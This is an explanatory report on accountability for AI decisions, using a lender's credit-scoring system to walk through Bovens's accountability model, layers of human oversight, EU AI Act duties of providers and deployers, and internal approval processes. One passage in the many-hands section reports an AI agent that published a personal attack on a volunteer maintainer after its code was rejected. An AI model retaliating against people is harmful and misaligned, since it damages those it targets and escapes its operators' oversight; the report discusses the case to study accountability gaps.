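# Accountability for AI decisions: who holds authority, how it is recorded, and what oversight can achieve

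## What accountability requires and who is involved in an AI system

Accountability for AI decisions concerns who must answer when an AI system decides, recommends or does something that affects people. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI system in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Organisations use such systems to sort job applicants, read medical scans and score borrowers. Nobody can fine or dismiss an AI system, so any answer has to come from the people and organisations involved with it, and there are usually many of them.

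Suppose a lender that makes small personal loans buys a credit-scoring system from a software vendor. The system reads each application and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer checks the recommendation before the applicant hears anything. European law calls the vendor the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It calls the lender the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The loan officers are reviewers, who check individual outputs and may accept or override them. If an applicant with two part-time jobs is refused because the system counted only one of her wages, who owes her an explanation, and what happens if nobody gives one?

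### An actor, a forum and consequences

Most writing on AI accountability uses a definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration who was writing about the institutions of the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a manager, a regulator, a court or an affected person. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

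Giving an account usually has three stages. If the refused applicant complains to a financial regulator, the lender first has to tell the regulator what it did and why. The regulator then questions the lender, perhaps asking why nobody noticed the missing wage. Finally, the regulator judges the lender's conduct. The lender might then face a fine, an order to reopen the case, or just bad publicity, which Bovens also counts as a consequence.

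The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes much of what is often called accountability. A vendor that publishes a description of its model on a website is providing transparency. The description may help a forum later, but no particular forum has asked for it and nobody can question the vendor about it. A cap on the size of loan that the lender's system may recommend is a form of control, because it directs conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify anything. Bovens treats accountability as one of several forms of control, and a mainly retrospective one, though he adds that people who expect hard questions tend to adjust their conduct beforehand. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) includes this forward-looking effect in a model that applies Bovens's stages to AI, with bank lending among its examples. The final stage is an update to the AI system, because protecting users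 from further bad decisions meets a greater need than punishing past ones.

Scholars disagree about how much consequences matter to accountability. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from volunteering information, but he chose the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot impose penalties but still obtain redress. Kun says that there is no accountability without a sanction. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's view that accountability follows a transfer of decision-making power, and that whoever handed over the power may demand reasons and take it back. This view fits a board that lets a credit manager run lending, but it fits a court much less well because the court never delegated anything to the lender, so Bovens's version is more useful here.

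*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, adds standards as a separate element. This addition is worth keeping because a regulator who asks whether the lender's system makes too many mistakes needs some prior idea of how many is too many. Forums also apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The lender's board will probably ask about unpaid loans, the regulator about legality and a consumer group about fairness, and the same conduct can satisfy the board but not the regulator or the consumer group.

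In Kun's model, the AI system is sometimes the actor, and a "responsible party" answers on its behalf. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system cannot be the actor because it cannot be sued, punished or made to feel remorse. An engineering manager interviewed for the paper said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". An AI system can generate an explanation, but a person or an organisation must bear the consequences.

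### Responsibility, liability, authority and oversight

In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) reviewed writing on AI in medicine and found that authors used "accountability" to mean liability, responsibility, transparency or answerability. Engineers used the word even more broadly, to cover blockchain and federated learning (a way of training a model across many devices without pooling their data). These tools may secure data or leave an audit trail, but none of them provides a forum to which someone must answer.

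Responsibility covers both a duty someone holds in advance and the blame or credit they deserve afterwards. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty for harm, and it may exist without fault. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision, or to permit a system to make it, within stated limits. Human oversight is monitoring by people who are assigned to the task and can intervene.

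Responsibility, accountability, authority and liability can fall to different people. The loan officer who let the refusal through had the job of checking it, so she had a responsibility and took part in oversight. She is also accountable, because her manager can demand an explanation and discipline her. But she has no authority to change how the system counts income, and if the applicant wins compensation, the lender will pay it. The head of credit had the authority to put the system into use. If nobody ever asks him to justify that decision, he has exercised authority without accountability.

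Nguyen and colleagues use the term nominal responsibility for a position in which someone is formally responsible but lacks the authority to intervene. They found only three passages on it in the literature and three in their interviews, and they caution that such counts do not measure how common a condition is. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, and leave everyone else with an illusion of control.

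### The lifecycle and its parties

People make many decisions about an AI system before a loan officer sees it. The OECD divides a system's lifecycle into planning and design, data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and retirement, and notes that these phases often repeat or overlap. It does not list buying a system or approving its use as separate phases. The Center for Inclusive Change raised the omission of purchasing in a comment on a draft of the US government's AI risk framework. It argued that control over a system passes from seller to buyer at purchase and returns to the seller whenever an update arrives. A lender that doesn't build its own systems can most easily reject one at purchase or approval.

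| Stage | What happens in the lender's case | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The vendor chooses what to predict; the lender chooses which loans to use it for | Vendor's product staff, lender's credit department |
| Data | A data broker supplies income and repayment histories | Broker, vendor's data staff, past borrowers |
| Development | Engineers train the model and decide what counts as income | Vendor's engineers, suppliers of software parts |
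| Testing | Testers measure errors on unfamiliar applications | Vendor's testers, sometimes outside experts |
| Purchase | The lender compares products and negotiates terms | Lender's buyers and lawyers, vendor's sales staff |
| Approval | Someone permits the system's use, within limits | Lender's managers, risk and compliance staff |
| Use | The system recommends; officers accept or override | Loan officers, applicants |
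| Change | The vendor sends an update, or the lender moves the passing score | Vendor's engineers, lender's credit department |
| Retirement | The lender switches the system off and decides which records to keep | Lender's technical staff, vendor, customers with open complaints |

NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its framework that the people who build and use a model differ from those who verify it. *Appendix A* to the framework points out that an outside supplier may tolerate more risk than the organisation that buys from it, and that the supplier's technology may be hard to inspect. For example, a vendor with hundreds of customers can tolerate an error that ruins one lender's reputation.

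The applicant appears in the table at the stage of use but has no part in running the system. The OECD counts her as a stakeholder and reserves the term "AI actor" for those with an active role in the lifecycle. It also recommends giving people harmed by an output information that lets them challenge it. This recommendation matters because, in Bovens's terms, the applicant is a forum only if some rule or practice obliges the lender to answer her.

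Each stage of an AI system's lifecycle needs its own account. Maranke Wieringa, who applied Bovens's model to algorithms, reached this conclusion in a systematic review, according to *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026). Policy documents cover the stages unevenly. MIT researchers used a language model to sort governance documents by lifecycle stage and found that they mentioned risks most often under deployment and operation, and less often under data collection. In the lending example, the missing wage may well be the result of an error in the data, made long before the lender was involved.

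### The problem of many hands

The refusal could have happened this way. The broker's file had room for only one employer, and the vendor's engineers treated that field as total income. The testers used a sample in which nearly everyone had one job. The lender's purchasing staff asked about overall accuracy but not about part-time workers. A manager set a target of thirty files an hour, and the loan officer accepted the refusal after two minutes on the file. Each person did something fairly ordinary, and none of them controlled the result.

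Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. Thompson thought the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, distort responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether that person could have acted otherwise.

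Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) examines the excuses that these two tests must withstand. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one person, it would excuse each of the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance is also no excuse when it results from negligence. To be responsible, a manager need not have foreseen the particular mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who allows officers two minutes per file should expect them to approve refusals without checking them properly.

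Even so, he concedes that in large disasters the harm exceeds the sum of what individuals did wrong. He proposes naming people in advance to monitor an organisation's structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, it is clear whom to blame, however many others contributed to the harm. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best tend to depend on it. Thompson admits it is ironic that his solution to the problem of many hands involves adding more people.

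Bovens lists four other options for a forum that has to act after the event: it can hold to account the organisation itself, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Judging each individual's contribution is the fairest option but requires the most facts. Holding the organisation to account is easier for an outsider, because a regulator can penalise the lender without working out which employee did what. But the vendor and the broker are also partly at fault in this case, and a penalty on the lender affects them only if the lender can pass it on.

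AI supply chains make this worse. Engineers whom David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation using a system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when separate components are combined. The missing wage is an example of the third, because a field covering only one employer does little damage until someone reads it as total income. The paper proposes keeping the organisation that uses the system mainly responsible, with regulation that recognises that suppliers also shape the risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the European Union's AI Act, which assigns duties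 along the chain, gives no core role to the outside firms whose tools AI agents rely on.

Nguyen and colleagues go further, concluding from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. Their test case is an agent, running on the open-source program OpenClaw, that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a popular software library after the project rejected its code. For over a week nobody could identify the agent's operator, so there was no one to give the answers the public demanded. This is an extreme form of what philosophers call a responsibility gap. But "impossible" is too strong, and the paper itself applies it only to an arrangement that stays as it is. Requiring every agent to carry its operator's name would have changed this arrangement, so the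 argument ends up close to Thompson's.

### Human oversight and its three layers

Oversight is the usual proposal for keeping a person in control, but until recently the term was vague. Gaube and colleagues' working definition describes human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Several people or organisations may share the work, and it is effective if it makes harms less likely or less severe.

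The last clause of this definition is hard to satisfy. A loan officer who approves every recommendation takes part in the process, but by this definition she provides effective oversight only if her involvement reduces the number of applicants who are harmed. The definition also separates oversight from accountability. An officer can correct a refusal that no forum ever asks about, and a court can question the lender years later even if it had no power to stop the bad decisions when they were made.

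The framework separates the task, here deciding on loans, from the oversight of the task, and divides oversight into at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs before they do harm. The loan officer who spots the missing wage and overrides the refusal works at this layer.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, the staffing or the procedure. An analyst might notice that people with several employers get refused unusually often and ask the vendor to correct the model.
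- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer at the lender could use complaints to insist on that correction.

The layers depend on one another. An officer who sees the same mistake five times in a week can correct the five files but not the model, so she needs a way to escalate the problem to someone with greater authority. Gaube and colleagues stress that their layers describe roles, so one person may fill several, which is likely in a small lender. Adding overseers does not automatically help. When they applied the framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two.

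### What the lender has to settle

A year after buying the scoring system, the lender adds an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions. The agent reads customers' complaints, looks up their accounts and refunds fees without an officer reviewing its decisions first. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need guardrails before deployment. Even with a single agent, the lender has to decide in advance much of what it could leave to an officer's judgement with loans.

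Between them, the two systems leave the lender with these questions:

- Which duties fall on the vendor, and which on the lender?
- Who inside the lender may approve a system, and who may refuse?
- How large a refund may the agent pay, and when must it stop and ask?
- What must the lender write down so that it can later explain a refusal or a refund?
- Can loan officers really catch the system's mistakes at the speed their managers expect?
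- Would their review reduce unfair treatment of some groups of applicants, or add to it?
- Who notices if the system gets worse after an update, or as borrowers change?
- If the applicant with two jobs suffers a loss, who compensates her?
- To whom can she turn if the lender's own answer does not satisfy her?

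## How duties are divided between the makers and users of an AI system

The lender's first question is which duties fall on the vendor and which on itself. The EU's AI Act of 2024 answers this in the most detail. Its fullest duties fall on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Annex III lists ranking job applicants and assessing whether a person is creditworthy, so the lender's scoring system counts as high-risk. The refund agent probably doesn't, because nothing on the list resembles returning a fee.

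In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a lender that wants its vendor to meet the Act's requirements has to write them into the contract.

### What the vendor must do

The vendor's duties resemble those of a manufacturer, who has to make a product safe before selling it. Articles 9 to 17 of the AI Act set out these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, shows that lawmakers left these articles largely unchanged.

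Article 9 requires a process for managing risk throughout the system's life. The vendor must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must design them out where that is technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information they need, with training where appropriate. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act gives no figures for these thresholds, so unless a technical standard or a regulator supplies them, the vendor decides how many wrong refusals are acceptable in its own product.

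Article 10 covers data and applies directly to the case of the applicant with two jobs. The vendor must examine its assumptions about what the data measure, such as the engineers' assumption that one employer's field showed total income. Its training and test data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A test sample in which nearly everyone had one job would be hard to call representative of people who apply for small loans.

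Before selling the system, the vendor must write technical documentation and make sure the system can keep logs. Article 13 also requires the vendor to give the lender instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it, and the oversight measures the lender should put in place. They must describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", which leaves the vendor some room to omit how the system performs for part-time workers.

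Article 14 requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. A loan officer must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help her stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence gives reason to doubt it. Article 15 requires the vendor to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to state the system's accuracy in the instructions.

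Articles 16 and 17 require the vendor to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of its managers and staff. Before the AI system goes on sale, the vendor must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. For credit scoring, the vendor carries out this assessment itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that postponed the duties, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones on the Annex III list that involve outside assessment bodies. The lender may therefore buy a system that nobody outside the vendor has checked, although the vendor must keep its documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it.

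### What the lender must do

The lender has a shorter list of duties, set out in *Article 26* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the Act. The first is to use the system according to the vendor's instructions. The lender must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

The requirement of authority is meant to prevent what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility. An officer whose manager discourages overrides has the job of overseeing the system but arguably not the authority. Support could reasonably include time, and a target of thirty files an hour leaves very little of it, but the Act sets no minimum. The Act also leaves the lender free to organise its own staff when carrying out the oversight measures the vendor has specified. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,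 warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned overseers. A chart of who reports to whom doesn't show that a loan officer has had any training or may reject a recommendation.

The lender must also make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. In the case of the missing wage, the lender can say that it controls almost none of the input if the broker's file goes straight into the vendor's system. The lender would find the duty much harder to escape if its own application form asked about second jobs and it never passed on the answers.

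Once the system is running, the lender must monitor it and pass relevant information to the vendor. If the lender has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. If an analyst finds that the system refuses people with several employers unusually often, the lender probably has to act. However, a lender subject to EU internal governance rules for financial institutions satisfies the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

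The lender must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Under Article 27, deployers of credit-scoring systems must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before first use. The 2026 law lets them refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

| Matter | Vendor as provider | Lender as deployer |
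|---|---|---|
| Data | Checks training and test data and the assumptions behind them | Checks the input data, so far as it controls them |
| Human oversight | Builds in the means to understand, override and stop the system | Appoints competent people with authority to use those means |
| Accuracy | Tests before sale and declares the results | Monitors the system in use |
| Information | Writes instructions for the lender | Follows them and informs applicants |
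| Serious faults | Corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls the system | Suspends use and notifies the vendor and authorities |

On most of these matters, each firm's work depends on the other's. Even a well-trained officer can't notice a missing wage if the vendor's screen shows her only a score. A screen that shows every source of income helps only if her employer gives her time to read it.

### When the lender becomes the provider

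A deployer can take on all of the provider's duties, sometimes unintentionally. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out when this happens, and the simplest case is rebranding. If the lender puts its own name on the scoring system and offers it to a chain of furniture shops, the lender becomes the provider, though its contract with the vendor may allocate the obligations differently.

A deployer also becomes the provider by making a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Moving the passing score is probably not such a change if the vendor assessed the system with an adjustable threshold. Retraining the model on the lender's own past borrowers may well be one, because new training data can alter the system's accuracy and the groups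 for whom it fails. Adding a feed of phone-bill payments is harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the AI Office, the Commission's AI body, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on duties along the supply chain.

The third route is repurposing. Suppose the refund agent's supplier sold it for customer service, and the lender starts using it to decide which late payers are creditworthy enough for a new loan. By changing the system's intended purpose, the lender has made it high-risk and become its provider.

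In each case the original supplier stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. It has to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A lender that ignored this restriction would have to test and document another company's technology without any right under Article 25 to that company's help.

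It makes sense to place the duties on whoever changed the system's purpose, since the original supplier may know nothing about the new use. But a small lender that makes such a change can take on a manufacturer's duties much faster than it can hire the engineers needed to meet them.

### What the 2026 law changed

Accounts of the postponement give different adoption dates because the law went through several steps. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates Parliament's vote to 16 June. The Council, which represents the member governments, followed on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July, when it was signed. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Without it, the duties for systems like the lender's would have started on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties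 because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

The European Parliament and Council also spelled out the help that an original supplier owes a new provider, and made firms liable to fines for withholding it. They weakened the existing duty on both the vendor and the lender to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. Firms must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any individual's level. Until Article 26 starts to require competent overseers, this weaker duty is the Act's main requirement for training the loan officers.

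An exemption for older systems may matter more to the lender than the delay. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. What counts is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If the vendor starts selling its scoring system in 2026 and leaves the design alone, it can sell identical copies in 2029, and neither it nor the lender will have the high-risk duties. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

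Credit models change often because borrowers and economic conditions do, so many vendors may lose the exemption quickly. The Act's original recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the AI Office's guidelines will also affect which changes end the exemption. In the meantime, the exemption gives vendors some reason to delay a redesign, including one that would count a second wage.

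### When the score is itself the decision

Data protection law already binds both firms but divides responsibility between them differently. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. It must also provide safeguards, which normally include a chance to obtain human intervention and contest the result.

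The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method broadly but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. The agency would not have to explain an automated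 decision to the applicant because it had not made one, and the lender that made the decision would generally not know how the score was calculated.

How this applies to the example depends on who calculates the score. If the vendor computes scores on its own account and sends the lender a number, its position is close to SCHUFA's, and it may be making automated decisions about people it never deals with. If it only runs software on the lender's instructions, the lender is mainly responsible for both the score and the refusal. The question is then whether two minutes of a loan officer's attention is enough to make the decision a human one.

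Under the ruling, the legal duties of vendors in SCHUFA's position depend partly on how often a customer's staff depart from the score, which the vendor may be unable to see. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A careful vendor would therefore write into its contract a right to know the customer's override rate.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore has no binding division of duties like the AI Act's, but its guidance covers AI agents much more directly. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January. Version 1.5, written by the government agency IMDA, followed on 20 May as *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as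 the legal publisher Conventus Law points out.

IMDA recognises more parties than the provider and deployer. The refund agent might also involve a developer of the language model, a company whose platform runs it, a firm that built the agent, and a payment company supplying the tool that moves the money. The first version grouped the platform company with the agent's builder, but the May version separated them. IMDA holds that the deployer remains accountable. It does not list duties for each of the other firms, but says the deployer should settle these by contract, particularly security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the contract leaves gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether it still accepts the risk of using the agent.

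IMDA also recognises in its guidance that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe. The lender should ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data. It should also look for technical features that provide some control, such as access keys limited to particular functions, a separate identity for each agent, and a record of every tool the agent uses. If a supplier can't offer these, IMDA suggests using an alternative, building one in-house or narrowing the agent's job. The lender might narrow the job by letting the agent see a customer's fees but not her full account history. IMDA also wants organisations to give users enough information to hold them accountable, which would help customers act as a forum in Bovens's sense.

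The voluntary NIST framework in the United States is more general. An organisation that follows it should document roles and responsibilities, adopt policies for the risks of third-party software and data, and plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems. The framework doesn't divide these tasks between the firm that makes a system and the firm that uses it. The vendor and the lender could both follow it in good faith while each assumed that the other was testing how the system handles people with two jobs.

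The lender has useful advice for the refund agent but few rules that bind its suppliers. The AI Act's high-risk rules probably don't cover the agent, and Singapore's framework doesn't require the payment company to agree to anything.

### When knowledge and control lie with other firms

Dividing duties between a maker and a user works best when one firm makes the system and another uses it. But Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argued that companies now often assemble AI products from services that other companies continue to run. For example, the vendor's scoring system might send pictures of payslips to a cloud company's text-reading service, combine the results with the broker's file, and run its own model on servers rented from the same cloud company. Each firm typically controls only its own part of the system.

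They describe several obstacles to accountability in such a chain. Each firm can see only a limited distance along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". The lender knows its vendor but may never have heard of the broker. A fault in one service also passes into every product that relies on it, and test results for the separate parts may not hold once someone combines them. The chain can also differ between cases, for example if the system calls an extra service only when a payslip is hard to read.

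Bargaining power is another obstacle. A large cloud company may have millions of customers and offer the smaller ones a standard contract, so each small customer depends on the company far more than the reverse. Cobbe and her co-authors argue that major providers use technology and law to gain control over these chains while keeping their own legal exposure low. The firms most able to fix a problem may therefore have the fewest duties.

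The paper appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it criticises a way of thinking about accountability rather than the final Articles 25 and 26, but the criticism still largely applies. Whether a firm counts as a provider depends heavily on whose name is on the product. In the example, the vendor's name is on it, so the vendor is responsible for the whole scoring system, including parts it rents and can't inspect. The broker knew that its file had room for only one employer, but the Act gives it neither of the two main roles.

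Cobbe and colleagues contrast this kind of thinking with the Court of Justice's approach to data protection, which asks who actually influences the processing of personal data. Several firms can be responsible for one chain of processing, even if some never have access to the data, but a firm is generally not responsible for stages it doesn't influence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a similar approach for AI, in which each firm's responsibility depends on its contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Under that test, the broker would bear some responsibility for the missing wage because it knew the limits of its file. The vendor would probably bear more, because it chose how to interpret the file and could have tested that choice. The lender could have asked applicants about second jobs.

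A test based on facts also has a drawback, because someone has to establish the facts. An applicant who wants to complain needs to know whom to complain to, and she can find out quickly from the AI Act's labels. Cobbe and colleagues accept that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account. It is also unclear how often the labels identify the wrong firm. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that researchers have documented relatively little about which companies supply which others.

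### How far contracts can close the gap

Defenders of the AI Act's approach can reply that the provider need not know everything if the law makes its suppliers share the information it needs. Article 25 does this in part. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Both sides have this duty, so a small vendor will be able to tell a large cloud company that refusing would put them both in breach. The 2026 law added AI models to the list and backed the duty with fines. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the AI Office may also publish free, voluntary template terms for these agreements.

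Requiring these agreements addresses the problem of suppliers who withhold what they know. A vendor with such an agreement could require the broker to explain each field in its file, and could then warn the lender in the instructions for use. However, the broker might argue that a file of data is not a "service" or a "component". The requirement also exempts most free and open-source tools. The lender is not a party to these agreements, so it depends on the vendor to ask the right questions and pass on the answers.

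Bargaining power will also remain a problem. The law requires an agreement but lets the parties decide much of its content, and a large supplier may offer every customer the same minimal terms. Singapore's advice to narrow or abandon a use when the contract has gaps is sensible here, because the freedom to walk away is often the lender's only leverage. The advice is weaker for a lender whose competitors all depend on the same supplier.

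Contracts help least with risks that no firm knows about. The broker and the vendor could describe the file and the model accurately, but neither would mention the missing wage if nobody had thought about people with two jobs. To look for such a problem, the firms would have to test the complete system together on realistic applications. The lender could make this test a condition of purchase. Before the system goes live, the vendor would run it on a few hundred of the lender's past files, including plenty from people with more than one employer, and both firms would examine the refusals.

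## Who inside an organisation approves an AI system before use

Testing the complete system on past files protects applicants only if somebody at the lender reads the results and can reject the system based on them. In the example, the head of credit both wanted the scoring system and authorised its use. He may have judged it well, but nobody without an interest in faster lending examined his reasons. A staged approval process divides this work among several people before the system affects any applicant.

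### From proposal to sign-off

Approval starts with a proposal from the department that wants the system. The proposal should describe the decision the system will inform, the people it will affect and the reason for using AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* advises federal departments to confirm that AI is the right tool, and to choose technology that needs less data if their own data are not good enough. The broker's file, which had room for only one employer, might have failed a check of data quality.

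Someone then assesses the risks, which takes several kinds of knowledge. The Canadian guide suggests consulting privacy, security, legal, data ethics and equity teams, with more consultation for riskier projects. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that departments must complete, instructs them to consult lawyers before developing or buying a system. Departments fill in the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, to check that the answers still match the system they built. The lender could do its first assessment before it signs the contract, while it can still withdraw, and its second after the joint test.

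Someone other than the person who made the assessment should challenge it. In 2011 guidance on financial models, US banking regulators called this "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A colleague in the credit department lacks the right incentives if his bonus depends on the same loans. A lawyer may lack the competence to ask how the vendor's engineers defined income. A junior risk analyst may have both but lack the influence to get her concerns about part-time workers acted on.

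Someone with recognised authority must next decide whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), written by the Australian government's legislative drafters, advises that a law permitting automated decisions must specify who may authorise the system. The drafters expect this to be someone senior, such as a minister or chief executive, and add that laws usually also specify who controls the system. A lender's chief executive may likewise approve a system she will rarely see in operation.

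For that reason, somebody close to the daily work needs the power to stop the system. A manager should be able to suspend the scoring system within minutes, even on little evidence, since the officers can decide loans by hand for a day. It should not be restarted until the person who approved it has seen what went wrong.

### A responsibility matrix for the lender

Many organisations set out such a process in a responsibility matrix, often known as RACI after its four roles. Each row is a task. The responsible people do the work, and the accountable person has the final say over it and answers for it. Consulted people give their views before the decision, while informed people hear about it afterwards. Several people may be responsible for a task, but only one may be accountable for it. The lender's matrix might look like this:

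| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose the system and its use | Credit product manager | Head of credit | Loan officers, vendor | Chief risk officer |
| Assess the risks | Credit analyst | Head of credit | Vendor, lawyers, privacy and complaints staff | Chief executive |
| Challenge the assessment | Analyst from the risk department | Chief risk officer | Vendor, outside tester | Head of credit |
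| Approve, restrict or refuse use | Chief executive | Chief executive | Head of credit, chief risk officer | Board, loan officers, vendor |
| Suspend the system | Operations manager on duty | Chief risk officer | Nobody beforehand | Chief executive, head of credit, vendor |
| Decide whether an update needs fresh approval | Analyst from the risk department | Chief risk officer | Vendor, credit analyst | Chief executive |

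The rule of one accountable person addresses the diffusion of responsibility that Gaube and colleagues found when a hiring system had two overseers. If the head of credit and the chief risk officer shared approval, each could reasonably assume that the other had checked the test sample for people with two jobs. The rule also means that if both managers want the final say, or neither does, the lender finds out while it is still filling in the table.

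The head of credit stays accountable for the risk assessment, even though he wants the system, because he knows the lending business and should have to defend his own proposal. The separate challenge and the chief executive's decision offset his interest in the outcome. In a lender with twelve employees, the chief executive might also be the head of credit, in which case a board member or an outside expert would have to provide the challenge.

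A matrix of this kind has two gaps. The first is that it shows who answers for a task but not to whom, so in Bovens's terms it lists the actor but not the forum. The lender can fix this by adding a column showing that the chief executive answers to the board, and that the chief risk officer can go to the board directly if the chief executive overrules him. The second gap, which is harder to close, is that the vendor appears only as someone to consult or inform, because an internal table creates no duties for another firm.

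### How approval rises with risk in Canada

A lender with dozens of AI tools cannot have its chief executive approve each one. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds most federal departments, sets the approver's rank according to the system's likely impact. The department completes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a share of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels.

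| Level | Expected impact | Share of maximum score | Final decision in each case | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | System may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | System may decide | Assistant deputy minister or deputy minister (accounts differ) |
| III | High | 51–75% | A person must decide | Deputy minister |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

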